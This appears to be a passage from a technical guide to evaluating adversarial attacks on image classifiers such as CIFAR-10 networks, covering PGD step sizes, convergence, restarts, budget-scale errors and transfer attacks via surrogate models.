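Khan and colleagues use $\alpha = 2.5\varepsilon/T$. The total travel is then 2.5ε whatever the number of steps, a quarter more than the 2ε needed to cross the whole permitted range from any random start. The step size also scales with the budget, which is useful because they test 35 values of ε from 0 to 17/255. A fixed α that suits a budget of 8/255 would be too coarse for a budget of 1/255.

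*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested PGD with five step sizes, taking ten steps each, on classifiers for cybersecurity data rather than images. Earlier work on the same problem had found PGD weaker than FGSM, but in this test PGD grew stronger as α rose and overtook FGSM from α = 0.05. The total distance the steps can cover is a better fit for this result than the paper's own explanation. At a budget of 0.30, ten steps of 0.02 cover only 0.20, while ten steps of 0.05 cover 0.50. The paper instead attributes the result to clipping, which it says keeps the smaller steps away from the edge of the budget, but clipping a value that has passed the edge leaves it exactly on the edge. The paper also recommends $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$, with which a value reaches the edge only if it starts at zero and every step moves it in the right direction.

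*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that the best step size and the number of steps needed differ substantially between defences and between attacks. Some attacks therefore adjust the step size as they run. Auto-PGD, part of AutoAttack, starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls.

Adaptive step sizes help only when the attack runs for a reasonable number of iterations. *SDM* (2026), which proposes a rival attack, compared several methods on a CIFAR-10 network with totals of 10 to 1,000 iterations. Auto-PGD's results stabilised only after 500 iterations and were poor at 20 or fewer. However, the experiment put Auto-PGD at a disadvantage by dividing each small total among five restarts. A total of 20 left four steps per run, which is hardly enough for a schedule that starts with large steps and refines them later.

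### Telling when the attack has converged

An attack has converged when more iterations would no longer change its result. The usual check is to plot the average loss and the remaining accuracy against the number of iterations; both curves should flatten. They may flatten at different times, because the loss can keep rising on images the network already misclassifies without changing the accuracy. A very small rise in loss can also lower the accuracy by pushing a few more images over the decision boundary.

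Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack succeeds more often. They estimate that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations with a step size of 1. An attack needs more iterations if the budget is larger or the step size is smaller. Ten or twenty steps may be enough on a particular network, but this needs to be checked.

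Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned the inspection of the loss curve into a number. Raw loss curves can zigzag for ever, as the one-pixel example does with steps of 4, so they track the best loss found so far. If $b_t$ is the highest loss up to step $t$, the test for an attack that raises the loss is

$$\frac{b_T - b_{T-10}}{b_T - b_0} < 0.01.$$

The last ten steps must contribute less than 1% of the total improvement. A ten-step attack cannot meet this condition because its last ten steps are the whole run.

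The meaning of a flat curve depends on how the sweep sets the step size α. If α stays fixed as $T$ grows, the attack takes more steps but keeps overshooting by the same distance, so the curve can flatten even though smaller steps would make the attack stronger. Under the $2.5\varepsilon/T$ rule, the steps get smaller as $T$ grows. A careful sweep varies both $T$ and α.

Habibi and colleagues varied the number of steps in an attack on a CIFAR-10 network whose units behave like coupled oscillators with random initial states. Clean accuracy was 86.81%. PGD at 8/255 with five restarts gave these results:

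| Steps | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 10 | 79.80% |
| 20 | 77.90% |
| 50 | 76.51% |
| 100 | 76.10% |

Stopping at 10 steps would have overstated the network's accuracy under this attack by at least 3.7 percentage points. The last doubling, from 50 to 100 steps, still lowered accuracy by 0.41 points, so the attack had nearly but not fully converged.

The same network's accuracy fell to 70.59% on adversarial images that Habibi and colleagues had made on a different network. The curve that levelled off near 76% was therefore at least 5.5 points above the true robust accuracy. Convergence means that running this attack for longer would lower accuracy little further, but there may still be harmful perturbations that it doesn't reach.

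The shape of the loss curve does not reliably indicate how robust a network is. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. The loss levelled off before the last step, but the adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves even when their accuracy under attack differed substantially. The number of steps before the first wrong label distinguished these networks better.

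### What restarts find

Mądry and colleagues used restarts to explore how the loss varies within the perturbation budget. For each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. The final perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the budget, so the runs had reached different local maxima. Yet the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers.

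"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectures that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does, though it acknowledges that isolated higher peaks might exist where gradient methods rarely reach.

Restarts help a little even if all peaks are about equally high, because a slightly higher peak can change the label from right to wrong for an image close to the decision boundary.

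In 2025, Mahdi and colleagues measured how much extra steps and restarts strengthen an attack on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They first increased the number of steps, then the number of restarts of a 40-step attack.

| Steps (one run) | Accuracy | Restarts (40 steps each) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52.23% | 1 | 52.23% |
| 200 | 52.13% | 5 | 51.94% |
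| 500 | 52.10% | 10 | 51.86% |
| 1,000 | 52.10% | 20 | 51.82% |

Going from 40 to 1,000 steps made the model misclassify only 13 more of the 10,000 test images. Using 20 restarts made it misclassify 41 more, with fewer steps in total. With 200 total steps, five restarts of 40 steps did better than a single run, though only by 19 images. Accuracy barely changes as steps or restarts increase, and Mahdi and colleagues conclude that the attack is reaching its full effectiveness. But a stronger attack, AutoAttack, reduced the accuracy of the main version of their model to 49.79%, about three points below its accuracy under 40-step PGD with five restarts.

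An older result suggests a larger effect from restarts. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack grew to 100 steps without restarts. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. He used a subset of 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about three points either way, so some of the 4.3-point difference may come from the choice of images. Still, the 100-step result alone would have suggested that a stronger attack would not lower accuracy much further.

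Restarts matter less when comparing models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reran its PGD attacks on transformer networks with three random starts per image. The attacks succeeded more often on both CIFAR datasets, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

The runs have to be combined image by image, just as different attacks do. Averaging their accuracies measures a typical run, so the result stays near the single-run figure however many runs there are. Combining them by image also saves computation, because each new restart only has to attack the images that survived the earlier runs.

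This method of counting is unfair to a network with random outputs. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), which proposes such a network, points out that even a clean image will fail if the evaluator shows it often enough. Even without an attack, a network that labels an image correctly 99% of the time has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 tries. The evaluator should instead estimate how often the network labels each finished adversarial image correctly.

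### Ways the attack goes wrong

Most mistakes weaken the attack and make the network look more robust than it is. The most common is using too few steps. Pintor and colleagues cite two published defences whose flawed evaluations used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD.

A step size that is too large has a similar effect but is harder to notice, because the perturbation reaches the edge of the budget and looks strong. If α is 2ε or more, every step moves nearly every pixel value to one end of its allowed range. The attack then tries only extreme perturbations and can jump back and forth over the region where the loss is highest. One sign of this is a best-so-far loss curve that flattens early, at a lower loss than smaller steps reach.

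Without clipping, twenty steps of size 2 can move a pixel value by 40 levels, five times a budget of 8, and the network then looks far weaker than it is at the stated budget. Code that clips around the previous iterate instead of the original image has the same problem because the limit moves with the image. Clipping only once, at the end, keeps the final image within the limit, but the attack has by then followed gradients computed on images outside the budget. Measuring the largest difference between each finished image and its original catches the first two errors but not clipping only at the end.

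The attack may also find an adversarial image and discard it. In the one-pixel example, steps of 4 make the loss alternate between 0 and 8. If the network mislabels the image at a loss of 8, an attack with nine steps succeeds, but one with ten steps returns the original image and is recorded as a failure. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last iterate, even if an earlier one had fooled the network.

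The attack should check the label at every step and save the worst image so far. This adds almost no computation, because the forward pass needed for each gradient already produces a prediction. A misclassified image should take priority over a correctly classified one with a higher loss. For example, with ten classes, an image with a true-class probability of 0.22 has a loss of 1.51 and is misclassified if another class has 0.30. An image with a true-class probability of 0.20 has a higher loss, 1.61, but is classified correctly if the other nine classes share the rest evenly.

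Finally, the attack may be increasing the wrong loss. Khan and colleagues trained their networks with an extra loss term that penalises sensitivity to small changes. In preliminary experiments, they left that term in the loss used for the attack. The term worked directly against the attack and made the networks look much more robust than they were. Khan and colleagues warn other researchers about this mistake. An attack should use only the part of the loss that reflects the network's decision.

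## Choosing and stating the perturbation budget

Researchers quote ε on several scales and do not always say which one. The usual CIFAR budget is written as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, and it becomes about 0.125 after a common preprocessing step that rescales the pixel values. Confusing 0.031 with 0.125 makes the budget four times too small or too large.

### Scales and conversions

Once the pixel values run from 0 to 1, many training programs also standardise them. They subtract the mean of the colour channel (all the red values in the training set, say) and divide by that channel's standard deviation $\sigma_c$. Subtracting the mean shifts the original and the attacked image equally, so it has no effect on the difference between them. Only the divisions change the budget:

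$$\varepsilon_{\text{0 to 1}} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{0 to 255}}}{255}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{standardised}} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{0 to 1}}}{\sigma_c}.$$

On CIFAR-10, $\sigma_c$ is about 0.25 in all three channels. Some networks instead take inputs from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to subtracting 0.5 from each pixel value and dividing by 0.5.

| Scale of the input | One pixel level | The usual CIFAR budget |
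|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0314 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0627 |
| Standardised, $\sigma_c = 0.25$ | 0.0157 | 0.125 |

A value of ε given without its pixel scale can easily mislead. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated FGSM with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, mislabelled at ε = 0.007. On a scale from 0 to 1, that would be nearly two levels of an 8-bit image, but they explain that it corresponds to one level after GoogLeNet's conversion of the pixel values.

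### Forgetting the standard deviation

The commonest error is to add 8/255 to an image that the program has already standardised. The real size of the perturbation is then

$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.25 = \tfrac{2}{255}.$$

A red value of 120 in a channel with mean 0.49 rescales to 0.4706 and standardises to −0.078. Adding 8/255, or 0.031, to the standardised value gives −0.046, which converts back to a pixel value of 122. A correct attack would add 8/255 before standardising and reach 128.

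The attack still appears to work, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any gradient entry. Every value moves in the right direction but only a quarter of the intended distance, so accuracy falls by less. The difference can be large. Kurakin and colleagues' targeted iterative attack on ImageNet did far more damage at a budget of 8 than at 2.

Clipping on the wrong scale has the opposite effect, making the network look much weaker than it is. Standardised values run from roughly −2 to 2, so a program that clips them to the range from 0 to 1 turns black into mid-grey, a change of about 125 levels, and lowers white by about 66 levels, from 255 to about 189.

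Khan and colleagues avoid both errors, as Inkawhich's tutorial does, by attacking the raw pixel values and standardising the result afterwards. Making standardisation the first layer of the network is equivalent. The attack code then handles only raw values, and backpropagation includes the division in the gradient.

### The first CIFAR-10 result

Goodfellow and colleagues also reported the first FGSM result on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several weighted sums) mislabelled 87.15% of the test images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, that budget is 25.5/255, more than three times today's budget.

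According to a footnote, the budget of 0.1 applied to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, not to raw pixel values, so it was one fifth of a standard deviation. If the preprocessing had only rescaled the images, the equivalent budget would be one fifth of the raw standard deviation of 0.25, or 0.05 (about 13/255). But pipelines for maxout networks usually also whitened the images, replacing the pixel values with combinations of them that are uncorrelated across the dataset. A limit of 0.1 on each whitened value does not correspond to any single limit on the pixel values. The 87.15% error rate therefore shows that one gradient step was enough to defeat a good network of 2014, but it isn't directly comparable with results at 8/255.

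### When the stated budget is not the one applied

Even a budget on the right scale may not be the one that the attack used. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, test whether adversarial training goes faster after some epochs of natural training. Their results for a network with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Accuracy | Budget listed in the appendix |
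|---|---|---|
| None | 70.16% | – |
| FGSM | 46.06% | 8/255 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 40.88% | 8/255 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 32.23% | 10/255 |
| AutoAttack | 36.23% | 8/255 |

The main results table doesn't list budgets, so the fall from 40.88% to 32.23% looks like the effect of 80 more steps. It is far too large for that, given how little accuracy Mahdi and colleagues' network lost when the attack went from 40 steps to 1,000. 100-step PGD also appears to beat AutoAttack, which suggests that the budgets differ, because AutoAttack contains improved versions of PGD along with other attacks. This happens for all eight models in the table, so the 10/255 is unlikely to be a misprint. Comparisons within the PGD-100 column are still fair because every model faced the same budget, but comparisons across columns are not.

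Researchers who specialise in catching such mistakes have made a more serious one. In the first version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reported near-zero accuracy at 8/255 for a defence that combines predictions from several noisy resolutions of an image. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025), who co-designed the defence, traced the result to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 from the previous round's output rather than from the original image. In Fort's replication, the perturbation reached 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could in principle reach 160/255.

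The error was hard to see because each round, taken alone, had clipped correctly. After correcting it, Zhang and colleagues still found the defence weak, with accuracy of 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 62% and 48% under AutoAttack. Fort reports a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the model. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images to disk and score them with a separate script that loads only the original data and the defence. Such a script can also measure the perturbations independently of the attack code.

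### 0.03, 0.031 and whole pixel values

Many papers round 8/255 (0.03137) to 0.031 or 0.03, which are slightly smaller budgets of 7.905 and 7.65 on the 0 to 255 scale. The network in the table above lost 8.65 points of accuracy when the budget grew by two levels and the attack by 80 steps, so the larger budget accounts for at most about 4.3 points per level. At that rate, using 0.031 would raise its accuracy by about 0.4 points and using 0.03 by about 1.5.

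Differences of that size can matter at the top of a leaderboard. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that one record-setting CIFAR-10 result before 2024 improved on its predecessor by 0.38 points, from 70.69% to 71.07%.

Attacks usually work with fractions of a level, but an image file holds only whole numbers. With a budget of exactly 8 levels, rounding each value to the nearest whole number can never break the limit, because the limit is a whole number. A budget of 0.03 equals 7.65 levels, so a value that has moved by the full budget rounds to a change of 8, which is over the limit. An attacker who respects that limit strictly can change a value by only 7 levels. Rounding may also undo a perturbation that had only just changed the label. If the attacker is supposed to submit an ordinary image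 file, the evaluator should round the values before scoring.

### How 8/255 became the convention

The original argument for small budgets, from Goodfellow and colleagues, was that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. This justifies a budget just under 1/255, not 8/255. For MNIST, they argued that a classifier should tolerate changes of 0.25 in each direction because the pixels are close to being either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits.

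There is no comparable argument for a particular budget on colour photographs. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues included 8 levels among several budgets for ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues then trained and tested their CIFAR-10 networks at 8 levels and their MNIST networks at 0.3, or 76.5 levels. They wanted a set of perturbations that captures perceptual similarity, and chose the L∞ limit because others had recently studied it as a natural one. Their main text does not explain why the limit should be 8. They released their networks with a public challenge to attack them, and later defences needed results that could be compared with theirs. RobustBench adopted the same budget for its L∞ leaderboards in 2020, which made results at any other budget harder to compare.

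The best reason to keep this budget is that it makes results comparable. A fixed budget also makes claims testable. Carlini and colleagues note that a defence without a stated threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes) is either impossible or trivial to refute. They add that an attack that exceeds the stated limit does not break the defence, even if it is instructive. By that standard, the corrected result refuted the claim about 8/255, but the near-zero result with the accumulating perturbations did not.

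They concede that such limits match real threats poorly, since real attackers seldom have to keep every pixel within 8 levels of its original value. They defend the practice on the grounds that a network that fails under so narrow a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. However, passing at 8/255 is no evidence of safety against an attacker who rotates the image or covers part of it. They also ask researchers to justify their choice of bound. A bound's widespread use is a better reason to choose it for comparing results than for supporting a security claim.

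### How large a budget can sensibly be

On the 0 to 1 pixel scale, a useful budget has a hard upper limit of ε = 0.5. No pixel value is more than 0.5 away from 0.5, so at this budget an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier's label for that grey image can be right for only one class, so true robust accuracy is at most 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100 for any network.

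Mądry and colleagues used the grey image to show that an earlier paper's result was implausible. That paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, but had tested only with FGSM. The grey image was well within that budget, but FGSM could not produce it, because it changes nearly every value by the full ε and then clips, which gives extreme values rather than grey ones.

The same reasoning gives tighter limits for particular images. If two images of different classes differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value, the image halfway between them is within the budget of both, and the classifier must misclassify it for at least one of them. At ε = 0.5, every pair meets this condition. At ε = 8/255, the two images would have to be within 16 levels of each other in every pixel value, which is rare for photographs of different things.

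People stop recognising the content of an image well before the budget reaches 0.5. Carlini and colleagues estimate that most CIFAR-10 images become completely unrecognisable at about 0.2 (51/255), whereas people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3. A sensible budget therefore depends on the dataset, and a score at 0.3 on MNIST has no equivalent on CIFAR.

### Do people still see the original class at 8/255?

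The formula for true robust accuracy keeps each image's original label fixed, which is fair only if no perturbation within the budget changes what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption after their projections suggested that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, no matter how much compute was used for training.

Their best network had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. They showed the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images it got wrong under attack to GPT-4 and to three people, all members of the research team. Each chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people later labelled the clean versions as well.

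Average human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and every participant's accuracy dropped by at least 21%. If people had labelled the other 7,371 attacked images perfectly, their average accuracy would be 90.46% over the whole test set and about 64% on the difficult images. GPT-4 scored 44.12% on the difficult images and 85.31% overall.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants and the network chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

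Three colleagues are a very small sample, as the paper acknowledges. Some of the images were also hard before the attack. With 93.68% clean accuracy, the network must have mislabelled about 630 of them in their original form, and people made mistakes on clean versions too. But the attack was designed to fool the network, not the participants. An attacker targeting people might have found confusing versions of some of the other 7,371 images, all of which the study assumed people would label correctly. The projected ceiling of about 90% is suggestively close to the human figure, but both are rough estimates and could agree by chance.

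The network's unusual robustness also matters. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work by Gaziv and colleagues, in which images made by attacking robust networks fooled people more readily than images made by attacking ordinary ones. An attack can fool an ordinary network with a pattern that looks like faint noise, but fooling a robust network mainly requires changes that make the image resemble another class. Invalid images are therefore likely to become a bigger problem as networks become more robust, and to be a small one for the ordinary networks on which most people first try FGSM.

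Later evidence is more limited. In a November 2024 lecture, Fort showed the audience two images that had fooled the multi-resolution defence within the correct budget. The audience chose from a short list of classes and mostly picked the network's wrong answers, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. Fort concludes that the field should reconsider what counts as a successful attack. Two selected images and a short list of answers can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Zhang and colleagues examined images from their own attacks on the same defence and found some perturbations interpretable and others apparently not.

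In 2026 Khan and colleagues took the opposite view, writing that a person would probably still give an image its original CIFAR-10 label even at 17/255, but they did not test this on anyone. Their networks had no adversarial training, so their attacked images may well have been easier to recognise than those in the 2024 study.

### Noticing a change, and what L∞ leaves out

A person may notice that something is wrong with an image and still name its class correctly. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested people at several budgets and found that they were poor at detecting attacked images at small budgets and drastically better at large ones. The paper concludes that perturbations at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks, and that smaller ones are more dangerous wherever a human operator could step in.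 This supports testing below 8/255. The study of invalid images gives a reason to doubt scores at 8/255, because some of the "errors" there may be reasonable answers.

The L∞ norm is a poor measure of how visible a perturbation is. Raising every pixel value by 8 makes a picture very slightly brighter. Raising a random half of the values by 8 and lowering the rest by 8 adds grain, which is easy to see against a clear sky and hard to see in fur. Both changes have an L∞ norm of 8 and the same Euclidean norm. Shifting the whole picture one pixel to the left can change values along a sharp edge by 200 or more, though a viewer would hardly notice.

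An L∞ budget excludes many harmless changes and allows some that are easy to see. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues called fuller measures of perceptual similarity an important direction for research. Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that check whether the image still shows its class, but such a check needs human judges or another model. L∞ is appealing because a program can verify it with one subtraction per pixel value.

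### Why a curve is better than one point

If no single budget is right, it makes sense to report accuracy at many, as Khan and colleagues did at budgets half a level apart. They compared six small CIFAR-10 classifiers, which combined two ways of training the main network with three final layers. The main network was trained either ordinarily or with their sensitivity penalty, which they call Lipschitz training. The final layer was a standard linear layer, a linear support vector machine (SVM), or GLVQ, which assigns an image to the class of the nearest learned example.

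The ranking of the classifiers changes with the perturbation budget, so a paper that reported only one budget could have recommended any of several designs. With no attack, the three ordinary classifiers lead with about 79% accuracy, against 76% to 77% for the others. At small FGSM budgets, the Lipschitz-trained linear and SVM versions clearly outperform their ordinary counterparts. This advantage shrinks as ε grows, and at larger budgets ordinary GLVQ overtakes both Lipschitz-trained versions.

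Khan and colleagues later write that Lipschitz training failed to improve the linear and SVM versions on CIFAR-10. That contradicts their description of the results at small budgets and, at best, fits the large-budget end of the curves. A stronger attack than FGSM or 20-step PGD with one random start could also change the budgets at which the curves cross.

Curves of accuracy versus budget are particularly useful for adversarially trained networks, because these are usually tested at the budget they were trained on. Mądry and colleagues plotted PGD accuracy above and below the training budget. At smaller budgets, accuracy was at least as high as at the training budget. Their MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above its training budget of 0.3, so its accuracy at exactly 0.3 did not indicate how it would do against a slightly larger perturbation.

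An accuracy curve takes little computation with FGSM because the sign pattern is the same at every budget. One backward pass per image is enough for the whole curve, and each further point needs only a forward pass. PGD has to be rerun for each budget, which at Khan and colleagues' settings means 680 gradient computations per image. Carlini and colleagues suggest instead using binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. Accuracy at any ε is then the share of images whose smallest successful budget is larger than ε, with that budget set to zero for images the network misclassifies without an attack. They recommend extending the curve until accuracy reaches 0%, which also tests the attack.

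## Attacking through a surrogate model

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs FGSM or I-FGSM on a surrogate model instead of the target. On CIFAR, the outcome often depends more on the surrogate than on whether the attacker takes one step or many. For example, one adversarially trained network kept 86% accuracy against images made by running PGD on one surrogate and 64% against those from another.

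### The procedure

1. Choose the surrogates. Each has an architecture, a training set and a training method. At least one surrogate should match the target in all three and differ only in its random initial weights. If the target had adversarial training, so should this surrogate.
2. Attack each surrogate with its own images and record its accuracy. If the attack barely harms the surrogate, a high score on the target is uninformative.
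3. Run FGSM or I-FGSM on every test image, using the true label and a budget in raw pixel units, and save the results. Let I-FGSM finish all its steps, even if the surrogate already mislabels the image.
4. Show the same saved images to every target, and let each target apply its own standardisation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, follow this rule, so chance differences between attack runs can't favour one target over another.
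5. Report the target's clean accuracy, its accuracy for each surrogate, and the lowest of these.

The classifier's accuracy under attack from each surrogate is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, so the lowest of these accuracies matters most. An average over surrogates would rise if the evaluator added one whose attacks fail. Counting an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every surrogate's attack gives a bound at least as tight as the lowest accuracy from a single surrogate.

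Most of the computation goes into making the images. Attacking the CIFAR-10 test set with three surrogates and 100 steps takes three million gradient computations, but testing the images on each additional target takes only 30,000 forward passes.

The advice to finish all the steps comes from an odd result in Mądry and colleagues' paper. They ran two iterative attacks on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. One raised the cross-entropy loss, and the other, called CW, raised a wrong class's score relative to the true class's. With white-box access, the attacks left similar accuracy, 45.8% for cross-entropy and 46.8% for CW. When the images were made on an independently trained copy, accuracy was 64.2% for cross-entropy and 78.7% for CW. A likely reason is that the usual CW loss stops rising once the wrong class is ahead, so the attack leaves the image just past the surrogate's decision boundary,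 and the target's boundary may be slightly further away.

### Why adversarial images transfer

Suppose that $g^s$ is the surrogate's input gradient and $g^t$ is the target's. FGSM on the surrogate adds $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g^s)$ to the image, which changes the target's loss by approximately

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g^s_i)\, g^t_i.$$

An entry raises the target's loss if the two signs agree and lowers it if they disagree. If the signs agree for a fraction $q$ of the entries, large and small alike, the sum is $(2q-1)$ times that of a white-box step. At $q = 0.5$ the attack has no effect on average. At $q = 0.6$ it has a fifth of the white-box effect. In the toy model with 3,072 inputs, that would move the output by about 0.19, eleven times as far as a typical random perturbation of the same size. The two networks therefore don't have to be very similar for an attack to transfer.

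Mądry and colleagues looked for such agreement on MNIST. They trained the same network twice from different random weights and measured the angle between the two gradients for each test image. The gradients were somewhat correlated, whereas gradients for unrelated images were not. When they trained both networks on FGSM examples instead, the correlation was much weaker and the transferred images lowered accuracy less. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because adversarial training also changes how far images lie from the decision boundary.

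Networks trained for the same task probably have similar gradients because they learn similar features, especially in their early layers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* with a surrogate trained on only 1,000 ImageNet images. They attacked its first layers instead of its output, changing each image until its early features resembled those of an image from another class. Although the surrogate labelled only 2.36% of test images correctly, the attack lowered the average accuracy of seven ordinary ImageNet networks from 66.99% to 26.69% at a budget of 0.1 (25.5/255).

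The shape of the surrogate's loss may also affect transfer. An adversarial image on a broad plateau of high surrogate loss is more likely to have high loss on the target than one on a narrow peak, because a small difference between the networks can put the target's peak elsewhere. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* by penalising large gradients near the adversarial image. The penalty raised I-FGSM's average success rate on seven ImageNet networks by 5.3 percentage points. They acknowledge that the link between flatness and transfer still lacks a theoretical explanation.

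### What the surrogate does to the score

Mądry and colleagues transferred adversarial images between CIFAR-10 networks of two widths. The "simple" network is a standard ResNet, and the "wide" one has layers ten times wider. Each pair of figures in the table below gives accuracy under FGSM and then 7-step PGD at 8/255. The surrogate and target always come from separate training runs, even when they have the same design.

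| Target | Clean | White-box | Simple natural surrogate | Wide natural surrogate | Simple PGD-trained surrogate | Wide PGD-trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, natural | 92.7% | 27.5 / 1.2 | 32.9 / 6.6 | 27.6 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 71.8 | 76.6 / 75.6 |
| Wide, natural | 95.2% | 32.7 / 4.1 | 34.9 / 10.9 | 21.3 / 0.0 | 80.2 / 79.1 | 80.6 / 79.7 |
| Simple, PGD-trained | 79.4% | 51.7 / 47.1 | 77.1 / 78.1 | 77.0 / 77.9 | 60.2 / 57.7 | 66.3 / 65.2 |
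| Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 56.1 / 50.0 | 85.8 / 86.4 | 85.6 / 86.0 | 73.3 / 72.1 | 67.0 / 64.2 |

Transferring attacks between two copies of the simple natural network is almost as damaging as white-box access. FGSM leaves 32.9% accuracy when transferred and 27.5% with white-box access, while PGD leaves 6.6% and 1.2%. Keeping the weights secret would protect this network very little if the attacker could train a copy.

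The wide PGD-trained network appears more robust than it is when the surrogate is poorly matched to it. The most damaging set of images from natural surrogates leaves 85.6% accuracy, 1.7 points below the clean figure. A paper that used only these surrogates could report that the network was almost immune to attack, but images from a PGD-trained copy reduce accuracy to 67.0% with FGSM and 64.2% with PGD.

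Images from PGD-trained surrogates lower the accuracy of natural networks by 14 to 21 points, while images from natural surrogates lower that of PGD-trained networks by less than 3. One plausible explanation is that natural networks rely on fragile patterns that PGD-trained networks have learned to ignore, but also use some of the sturdier patterns that PGD-trained networks depend on.

The surrogate's width also matters, though less than its training method. Each PGD-trained target is most vulnerable to images from a PGD-trained copy of its own width. For the wide target, replacing the wide copy with a simple one raises accuracy under PGD from 64.2% to 72.1%.

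### A transfer attack that beats the white-box attack

The wide natural network is less accurate on adversarial images made with a wide copy (21.3% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD) than in the white-box test (32.7% and 4.1%). An attacker with full access can do everything a transfer attacker can, so a good white-box attack should lower accuracy at least as much. The reversal therefore suggests a problem with the white-box attack. Running 20 white-box PGD steps instead of 7 lowers accuracy only to 3.5%.

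Mądry and colleagues do not explain it, so what follows is conjecture.

The two scores may belong to different training runs, and the copy used as the transfer target may have been more fragile, but the rest of the table gives little support for this. Images from the simple natural surrogate were slightly less effective against the wide target than against the simple one, so the wide target was not unusually easy to fool. The wide surrogate stands out more, because its images reduced the simple network's accuracy to 27.6% and 1.4%, almost exactly what the simple network's own gradients achieved. This copy's gradients may have been unusually effective for crafting attacks.

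Overconfidence could explain why the white-box attack failed on 4.1% of images. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the probability of the true class approaches 1, and if the computer rounds that probability to exactly 1, the gradient can vanish, leaving the attack no direction to follow. But if both copies had this problem equally often, the surrogate would also have left about 4% of images almost unchanged, and the target would have classified most of them correctly. The target's accuracy was 0.0%, so there were hardly any such images, and the explanation works only if one copy was much more affected than the other.

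Some independent evidence suggests that gradients at clean images are poor guides for attacking these natural networks. Adding a small random step before FGSM lowered the wide natural network's white-box accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1%, but raised the wide PGD-trained network's accuracy from 56.1% to 60.3%. However, the random step helped the attack on the simple natural network just as much, and that network's copies show no reversal.

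An evaluator could narrow down the cause by attacking each wide copy with its own gradients and with the other's, which gives four accuracies. If one copy produces the stronger images for both targets, the surrogate's gradients are the cause. If one copy is easier to fool with both sets of images, the target is the cause. Repeating the white-box attack with a loss computed on the class scores, before the network converts them into probabilities, would test the overconfidence explanation.

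### Do one-step attacks transfer better?

In the CIFAR-10 table, PGD transfers far better than FGSM between naturally trained networks. When the attack is computed on a copy of the simple network, for example, that network's accuracy is 32.9% under FGSM and 6.6% under PGD. By contrast, Kurakin and colleagues concluded from ImageNet that one-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones and are therefore the best choice for black-box attacks.

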